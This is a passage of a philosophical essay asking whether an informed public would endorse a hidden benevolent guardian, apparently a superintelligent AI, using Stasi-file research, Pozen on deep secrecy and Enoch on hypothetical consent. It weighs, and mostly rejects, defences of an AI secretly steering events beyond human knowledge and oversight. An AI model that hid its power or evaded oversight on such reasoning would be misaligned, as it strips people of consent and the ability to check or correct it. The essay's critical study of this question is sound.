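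People who blame the bureaucracy may also have other reasons for not applying. Another man had filled in the application form more than once without sending it. He blamed the paperwork, but then said he didn't want to read who had betrayed him, and he suspected a former partner. Hertwig and Ellerbrock argue that applying is easier than getting a passport, so the effort is small compared with what people might learn.

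Many of the people Hertwig and Ellerbrock interviewed wanted to protect their relationships. One woman thought her sister had been an informant and feared a serious rift in the family if the file confirmed it. A pastor expected to be angry with whoever had informed on him, but he thought the Stasi had probably forced that person to do it and didn't want to hurt the informant by bringing it up. None of those interviewed seemed to consider that the file might clear the person they suspected. The researchers think this fits the theory that people avoid whichever choice they could regret most.

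Some people refused to read their files as a political protest. One man who had been loyal to East Germany objected to asking the new state for permission to read what he regarded as his own file. His objection had little to do with fear of the contents, so counting him among people who are happier not knowing would be a mistake.

These choices resemble Spain's pact on a small scale, because people gave up knowledge to keep the peace with those around them. None of the people interviewed mentioned punishment, accountability or an apology. Not looking at their files protected informants as well as friendships, but anyone else the same informant had reported on could still read their own file.

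#### How far the sample can be trusted

The 134 volunteers are not a representative sample of people who haven't read their files. They got in touch after hearing about the research on the radio, in newspapers or at a museum event in Dresden. People who had never got round to applying had little reason to contact the researchers, so the sample probably contains too many people with firm reasons for refusing. The volunteers were all at least 47, with a median age of 65.

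Interviews for the survey began in November 2017, almost 26 years after parliament passed the law, and people may not have remembered or fully understood why they first decided not to look. Hertwig and Ellerbrock accept that people reconstruct their reasons, but argue that the reconstructed reasons still shape the stories people tell about themselves. Other researchers can't check the survey answers because the volunteers asked for access to such personal material to be restricted.

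The people who suffered most under the regime are also missing from the longer interviews. Some of those interviewed had been unable to study or emigrate, but none reported imprisonment or physical abuse. In *The Unread Stasi Files*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview with both researchers, Hertwig says that people who suffered severe hardship are much more likely to want to read their files. This is a reason for caution in using the volunteers' answers to defend a hidden guardian. If its interventions had deprived some people of a career or a marriage for the good of everyone else, those people might be the keenest to find out.

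### Declining the details

Everyone who declined to read their Stasi file knew that the Stasi had existed and roughly what it had done, and the volunteers suspected that it had targeted them. They chose not to learn details such as an informant's name or what a neighbour had reported. But someone living under a perfectly hidden guardian would not know that there was a power to ask about.

The difference matters because people can use the general fact even if they never learn the details. East Germans who left their files unread could still decide what they thought of the old regime, argue about the new law and vote for parties that supported or opposed it. The man who refused to ask for permission could protest only because he knew the file existed.

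The law also let people in the same family make different choices. Hertwig and Ellerbrock interviewed a former teacher educator whose daughter mentioned having read her own file. The mother had good reason to think the file mentioned her too, but she didn't ask what it contained. She could stay ignorant of the details without making her daughter do the same.

People could also change their minds. A man of 80 reconsidered his long-standing decision not to read his file after hearing a woman of his generation describe what reading hers had been like. In the Max Planck interview, Ellerbrock says that younger people are showing an interest in their parents' and grandparents' files. Spain's pact similarly lost support as a new generation grew up. People in both countries could reconsider because they knew there was something they hadn't looked into.

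A defender of the guardian can fairly object that the Stasi was cruel, and that people might have felt no need to open the files of a kind secret service. Some loyal East Germans even thought the Stasi's surveillance was normal and necessary. But someone can think a secret service is necessary without wanting to be unaware that it exists, and nothing in the interviews suggests that these East Germans wanted to be unaware of the Stasi.

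Schmidt and a former Stasi officer came closest to wishing for ignorance on everyone's behalf. Both thought it would have been better if the files had burned. The officer believed that revelations about informants had destroyed the lives of hardworking people. A fire would have spared those people, but it would also have prevented Jahn from learning why he had lost his place at university. Even after a fire, Germans would have known that the Stasi had existed and that its files were gone.

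## Does the evidence show that an informed public would endorse a hidden guardian?

No study has asked a representative sample of people whether they would want a hidden guardian to stay hidden. So the evidence supports the endorsement claim only if we can infer what people would say about a guardian from what they do about test results, divorces and secret police files. That inference seems very weak. A better defence of the claim starts from a theory of what is good for a person, instead of simply extrapolating from surveys.

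### What an informed adviser would want

To make sense of an informed public endorsing its own ignorance, philosophers separate the informed person who gives advice from the uninformed person who receives it. Without that separation, the idea sounds contradictory, because people who know about the guardian are no longer unaware of it.

Peter Railton set out a theory of this kind in 1986. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his own body and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, and for Railton that is what it means for them to be in Lonnie's interest.

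In the 1990s, Michael Smith distinguished between treating a better version of yourself as an example to copy and treating it as an adviser who allows for your weaknesses. Suppose a squash player has just lost and is furious. A perfectly calm version of him would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But the real player would probably hit his opponent if he got that close, so the calm version would advise him to leave the court.

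An adviser can therefore know something and coherently want the person she advises not to find out. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) mentions a familiar case, the surprise birthday party. If the guest of honour knew the full plan and could advise the host, she would probably tell the host to keep it secret.

A defender of the guardian can now restate the third step of the argument using an imaginary adviser for each member of the public. The adviser knows about the guardian, understands how the person's life would go with and without that knowledge, and cares only about that person. The adviser sees that the news would frighten the person or make their efforts feel pointless. Nobody can do anything about an all-powerful guardian, and people seem to avoid information most when they can't act on it. So the adviser would want the person not to know. If most people's advisers agree, an informed public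 endorses the concealment.

#### Doubts about the adviser

David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned theories of this kind in the mid-1990s. Sobel argued that an adviser who has to compare lives needs to know what each is like from the inside, but that nobody can know this about all of them at once, because some lives depend on not knowing about the others. For example, someone who has seen the whole world can't experience the contentment of a villager who has never heard of anywhere else.

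This is close to the guardian's case, because the adviser has to judge what it is like to live unaware of something she knows. She might remember her life before she found out, but only as someone who now suspects that the guardian arranged her successes. Her memory may still be good enough for a rough comparison, since people make sensible judgements about lives they haven't led.

Rosati doubts that a fully informed version of a person would have authority over the original, because full information might change her so much that her original self has no particular reason to care what she thinks. An adviser who knew everything the guardian knows might come to see human beings roughly as the guardian does, and her approval would then add little to the guardian's own.

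The two doubts don't matter much for Lonnie, whose adviser only needs to know a fact or two about dehydration, but they matter more when an adviser has to compare two whole ways of living.

An adviser may also care whether anyone asks permission. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), David Enoch borrows an example from Japa Pallikkathayil about a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. An adviser who understood this would want you to ask. Similarly, an adviser could think the guardian's protection excellent and still not want it to hide from someone who has never agreed to that. So the adviser theory shows that the endorsement claim makes sense, but doesn't settle whether the advisers would endorse a hidden guardian.

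#### Who makes people powerless?

The defender's argument relies heavily on the news being useless. Watson's APOE result was useless because nobody could cure Alzheimer's, which was true whether or not he knew the result. But concealing a guardian is part of what leaves people unable to act, because they can't ask for its help or refuse its protection without knowing it exists. Pozen draws on the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who pointed out that people can't defend themselves against a perfectly kept secret, however vigilant or clever they are.

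The defender can reply that people couldn't overthrow an all-powerful guardian even if they knew about it, but that rules out only one response. People at risk of Huntington's disease can't prevent it, yet those who know their test result still seem to plan differently. A benevolent guardian would also presumably listen to some requests. If it ignored them all, knowing about it would be less useful, but the guardian would be harder to call benevolent.

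### How a guardian differs from a test result

Even if advisers often favour ignorance about medical results, we would need a reason to think they would also favour ignorance about a hidden guardian. The two cases differ in ways that seem to matter.

People in the studies knew what they were declining to find out. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero require this by definition, and Scheppele's distinction between shallow and deep secrets helps explain why it is important. She imagines an employee whose boss held a private meeting about her performance. If the employee knows that the meeting took place but not what was said, the secret is shallow, and she can ask about it, complain or let it go. If she doesn't know there was a meeting, the secret is deep, and she can't even decide whether to look into it.

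Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know that there is a secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. On this scale Tegmark's protector god is a slightly shallower secret than a guardian nobody has ever imagined, because people wonder whether it exists, though wondering doesn't help them much if they have no way to check.

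The defender could say that this doesn't matter, because the *adviser* knows the question even if the person she advises doesn't. But then the surveys are weak evidence of what the adviser would want. Nearly all the respondents were deciding whether to hear an answer, and would still have known afterwards that there was one. The main exception is De Brigard's students, since those who chose to stay in a simulated life also agreed to forget having had the choice.

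People in the studies could also change their minds, as some people at risk of Huntington's do when symptoms appear. A refusal may therefore mean only "not now", and some who refused might have decided differently if they could never have found out later. The guardian could promise to reveal itself to anyone who began to want to know, but it would have to do so without everyone else noticing.

People who decline test results or a date of death are also choosing not to know about their own fate, which is different from not knowing who rules them. Nobody gains power over Watson because he hasn't read one of his genes. A hidden ruler gains power from people's ignorance, because they can't object to its decisions or compare its results with its aims. Pozen argues that officials who keep deep secrets tend to make worse and more self-interested decisions, since so few people can challenge them.

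The guardian is benevolent by definition, so the defender can say this danger doesn't apply. But if the public endorses the guardian only because its benevolence is guaranteed, the endorsement covers only an ideal guardian. Anyone deciding about a real AI system would want to know whether it was as benevolent as it seemed, and secrecy removes most of the ways to find out.

Finally, someone who leaves an envelope unopened knows where the gap in her knowledge is, whereas a guardian that secretly steers events leaves people with false beliefs. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. If the plot stays secret, other people see only that the prime minister was alive one day and dead the next. They may attribute the death to chance or find a mistaken explanation, and Pozen warns that such misunderstandings can compound.

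The same could happen when the secret power is kind. Suppose a guardian keeps diverting floods away from a town. The residents conclude that the river is safe, credit the mayor's new wall and build more houses on the bank. They think they already know why the town stays dry, so they haven't declined to find out, and they are basing decisions on a mistake. People may prefer to leave some questions unanswered, but that isn't evidence that they would accept wrong answers to them.

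### Why the choice can't be individual

A clinic can tell one patient her results and not tell the next patient his. A guardian would find it much harder to tell only the people who wanted to know, because they would tell others. It could reveal itself only to those who would keep quiet, but that would leave out everyone who wanted both to know and to talk about it. Or it could make sure that nobody believed the people it told. In the Greek myth that gave Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero their title, Apollo gave Cassandra the power to foresee the future and then cursed her so that nobody would believe her. A guardian that did the same would satisfy people's curiosity but make them look deluded.

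So in practice the guardian's existence must be either kept from everyone or disclosed to everyone. This makes the secrecy hard to justify by individual preferences, because even a very popular preference is rarely unanimous. If each person prefers ignorance with probability p, and people's preferences are independent, the chance that all n members of a group prefer it is pⁿ. The table uses two figures from the German survey, in which about 88% did not want to know when they would die and about 57% did not want to know whether there is life after death.

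| Group size | Chance that all prefer ignorance, if 88% of people do | If 57% of people do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53% | 6% |
| 20 | 8% | About 1 in 76,000 |
| 100 | About 3 in a million | Practically zero |

Preferences probably aren't independent, since friends and relatives tend to think alike. Suppose that in half of all groups each member has a 98% chance of preferring ignorance, and in the other half a 78% chance. The average is still 88%, but about a third of groups of 20 would be unanimous, compared with 8% if preferences were independent. The dissenters are more concentrated in some groups, but in a city of a million adults there are still about 120,000 of them.

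The defender could fairly say that most of these people would probably be unsure rather than eager to know. If only 4.2% positively want the information, as in the German survey, there is about a 42% chance that nobody in a group of 20 does. But for a group of 100 the chance is only about 1%. The people who are unsure also haven't agreed.

#### May a majority decide for everyone?

If the guardian reveals itself, people who would have preferred ignorance lose it permanently. Either choice will disappoint someone, so it isn't obvious why the minority should get its way. Majorities settle many questions that need a single answer, such as which side of the road to drive on.

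People who lose an ordinary vote, such as one about which side of the road to drive on, can see the result, watch how it works out and campaign to reverse it. Under a hidden guardian, neither the losers nor the winners could do any of this.

Being unable to find out about a guardian also seems worse than knowing about one unwillingly, although people who care a great deal about their peace of mind might disagree. Someone who dislikes the thought of a guardian can avoid reading about it, much as people avoid the news, though she can't forget that it exists. That may be a real loss if her pride in her work depended on thinking that nobody was helping. But someone who wants to know who governs her, and can't find out, loses the chance to do anything about it.

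A majority that chose ignorance for everybody would also be presuming that other people don't want to know, which Andorno says nobody may do. Hirshleifer's two people, who want news held back until they have agreed to share their losses, avoid this problem because both gain from waiting and both agree to it.

### Voting on what kinds of secret to allow

Governments face a milder form of the guardian's problem. Citizens might approve of a secret policy if they knew about it, but asking them would end the secrecy that makes it work. The political theorist Dennis Thompson discussed this problem in a 1999 article on democratic secrecy. Pozen reports that Thompson compared it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

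Thompson's solution is to make the rules for secrecy public, even if the secrets themselves are not. For example, the police can't announce the date of a raid on the local mafia, because the mafiosi would hide. But the public can openly debate and approve a rule that lets the police keep such dates secret. Citizens then know what kinds of secrets exist and who keeps them.

A rule of this sort can even cover the existence of a secret. In the United States, an agency asked for a document may refuse to confirm or deny that it exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) finds no reason for a rational public to reject this practice, provided the public has debated the acceptable grounds for refusal and procedural checks are in place. The person who asked still learns that the document might exist and that the agency is entitled not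 to say.

This suggests a stronger case for the guardian than the surveys do. A society that hasn't yet built a superintelligent AI could vote on whether a future one should be allowed to hide. A vote in favor would be actual consent from people who knew the question. Pozen describes how this kind of consent can work over time. People decide what to keep secret, live without the information for a while, then evaluate what happened once it comes out.

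But the vote would limit how well the guardian could hide. Everyone would know afterwards that there might be one, so unless people also forgot the vote, it could be at most about as hidden as Tegmark's protector god. The voters' children wouldn't have voted, and they could reconsider the rule as adults only if the guardian would obey a new vote against it.

People would also need some way to evaluate the guardian later. They could require it to reveal itself after thirty years, or to report to inspectors in the meantime. Pozen thinks it helps to let more kinds of people into a secret, even if the public never hears of it. If the CIA told Justice Department lawyers about its assassination plot, the lawyers would probably object that it was illegal. A guardian with inspectors and a fixed date for disclosure could claim some democratic authority. It would also be more like a well-supervised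 secret service than the guardian in the endorsement claim, which nobody oversees and which never has to reveal itself.

Pozen doubts that a people can democratically authorise secrets that nobody outside a small circle can learn about, check or influence. He compares this to a vote to give up the right to vote. The same doubt applies to a public vote for a guardian with no inspectors and no end date. Such a vote would bind the people who voted against it and everyone born later, unlike an irrevocable personal choice such as joining a religious order for life, which binds only the person who makes it.

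#### Secrecy without endorsement

Immanuel Kant proposed a stricter test in 1795. He held that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is incompatible with being made public. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick disagreed. He thought it could be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly quiet.

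The guardian seems to fail Kant's test, since it can't announce that it is hiding without giving itself away. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the test applies to the general principle rather than the particular act. Someone could publicly defend the principle that a benevolent protector may hide, and doing so wouldn't expose any actual protector. Whether the guardian passes then depends on whether a rational public would accept that principle, which is the question we started with.

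Sidgwick's view supports a hidden guardian better, but a defender who adopts it gives up the claim that an informed public would endorse one. Sidgwick held that good results justify the secrecy whether or not people would approve of it, and he thought it might even be best if most people rejected the idea that such secrecy can be justified.

Other defences of secrecy have the same drawback. The political philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues that a state acts beyond its democratic authority when it resorts to secrecy, but that its action may still be vindicated. According to a post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2026), secrecy may sometimes be necessary, but it is questionable whether necessity is enough to make it legitimate, because secrecy shuts citizens out of making the policy. Perhaps a guardian that had to hide to prevent a catastrophe would be vindicated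 in Mokrosinska's sense. If so, preventing the catastrophe would justify the hiding, and it wouldn't matter how many people prefer not to know when they will die.

### Predicting what people would want

When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask her relatives what she would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly only about 68% of the time.

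In 2014, Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". Researchers would ask a large number of people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as their age and sex. When a patient couldn't decide for herself, the predictor would estimate what she would choose, based on the answers of people like her. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a more personal version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writing and medical records.

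Suppose 80% of people like the patient would refuse a ventilator. Doctors who follow the predictor will be right in about 80% of such cases, which is better than relatives do on average. A defender of the guardian could say that it does the same thing on a larger scale. It can't ask people whether they want to know about it, so it predicts their answer and acts on that. An all-knowing guardian would hardly ever be wrong.

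Critics of the predictor object that it treats the patient as a typical member of a group. She might be one of the 20%, and the fact that most people of her age refuse ventilators isn't her own reason for refusing one. She might also have wanted her daughter to decide, even if her daughter was more likely to get it wrong. The personal version answers part of the first objection, because it uses what the patient herself wrote, but she may have changed her mind since. All the versions also rely on what people say about imaginary situations, which in the studies of genetic tests was a poor guide to what they did.

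These are reasons to use a predictor carefully, perhaps as advice to relatives, but they don't show that it is useless. Its defenders can reply that somebody has to decide, and that a good guess about what the patient would want is better than a bad one. That reply is weaker for the guardian, because most of the circumstances that make it persuasive in the patient's case are missing.

| | Unconscious patient | Public under a hidden guardian |
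|---|---|---|
| Could anyone ask them? | No | Yes, if the guardian gave up some secrecy |
| Have researchers asked similar people the same question? | They could | Not in any representative study |
| Can the decision differ from person to person? | Yes | No |
| Can anyone else challenge it? | Yes, relatives and doctors | No |
| Can they object afterwards? | Yes, if the patient recovers | No |

Like the doctors, the guardian can't avoid deciding, since it either hides or doesn't. But the doctors' patient is too ill to answer questions, whereas the public could answer, and the only obstacle to asking is the secret whose justification is in question. The guardian could also ask in general terms without revealing that it exists, for instance by arranging an anonymous opinion poll. That would be better than nothing, though people's general opinions about not knowing have been poor predictors of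 their actual choices.

An all-knowing guardian could predict perfectly what every informed person would say, so it wouldn't need a poll, and the worries about data and accuracy would disappear. We would still have to ask whether a correct prediction that someone would agree can substitute for her agreement.

### What would hypothetical consent justify?

The fourth step of the argument is that endorsement by an informed public would help justify the concealment. Ronald Dworkin objected to this type of argument in the 1970s, when he criticised John Rawls for basing principles of justice on a contract that people would make under imaginary conditions. Dworkin said that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which doesn't help someone who is thirsty now.

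Enoch also discusses the objection that hypothetical consent may add nothing to the reasons a person would have for consenting. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live, so perhaps her wish to live is enough to justify the transfusion. Similarly, if people would endorse the guardian's silence because the truth is painful and useless, the defender could argue directly from the pain and uselessness, without appealing to their endorsement.

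Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can survive both objections in some cases. He replies to the second that people may have different reasons for agreeing, and that sometimes it matters only that they would agree. One patient would accept the transfusion because she fears death and another because she wants to finish a philosophy paper, but a doctor doesn't need to know which reason a patient has.

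To show when hypothetical consent matters, Enoch compares two unconscious patients who need blood but would refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One would refuse because he is afraid of needles, a fear he may well wish he didn't have. The other would refuse because she is a Christian Scientist, and her faith is central to who she is. Enoch thinks doctors may give the first patient blood. He isn't sure about the second, but he is confident that treating her is more troubling, because it attacks something she deeply identifies with.

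Enoch calls the value at stake nonalienation, roughly a person's ability to live by her own deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can be relevant to it, because what someone would agree to can show what those commitments are. He adds that it would be much less wrong to hide a transfusion from the man who fears needles than from the Christian Scientist. A defender of the guardian could argue that if people's wish to know about it were only a passing curiosity, hiding from them might not be very serious. But a devout person may have organised her whole life around finding out whether a higher power exists, and a committed democrat might care just as much about who governs her.

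People also care about having the final say, which Enoch calls sovereignty. He imagines that his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, and perhaps he would agree with her if he thought harder about his diet. But it is his dinner, and once he has insisted, it doesn't matter what he would have decided under other conditions. Hypothetical consent can't replace actual consent when the point of asking is to let someone decide.

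Enoch thinks people care about both values in politics, but he is especially confident that they care about sovereignty. He imagines a dictatorship that fits well with everyone's deep commitments but gives them no say in how it rules. He would count the fit in its favour, but points out that it is still a dictatorship. So he concludes that hypothetical consent can't make political authority legitimate.

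David Estlund has argued that if it would be wrong for someone to refuse consent to an authority, her refusal may not count. A defender of a hidden guardian could say that it would be wrong to refuse protection that saves millions of lives. Perhaps it would, and that would be a reason to accept the guardian's power. But it doesn't show that people would be wrong to insist on being told about the guardian, unless it could save those lives only by hiding.

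If Enoch is right, the fourth step holds only in a weak form. Evidence that the guardian's secrecy fitted everyone's deepest commitments would matter, but it wouldn't give the guardian the authority that actual consent could. The protector god's care to preserve people's *feeling* of control wouldn't help much either. In a later paper, Enoch writes that a life is more autonomous the more control a person has over it, and someone can feel in control of her life while a guardian makes the important decisions.
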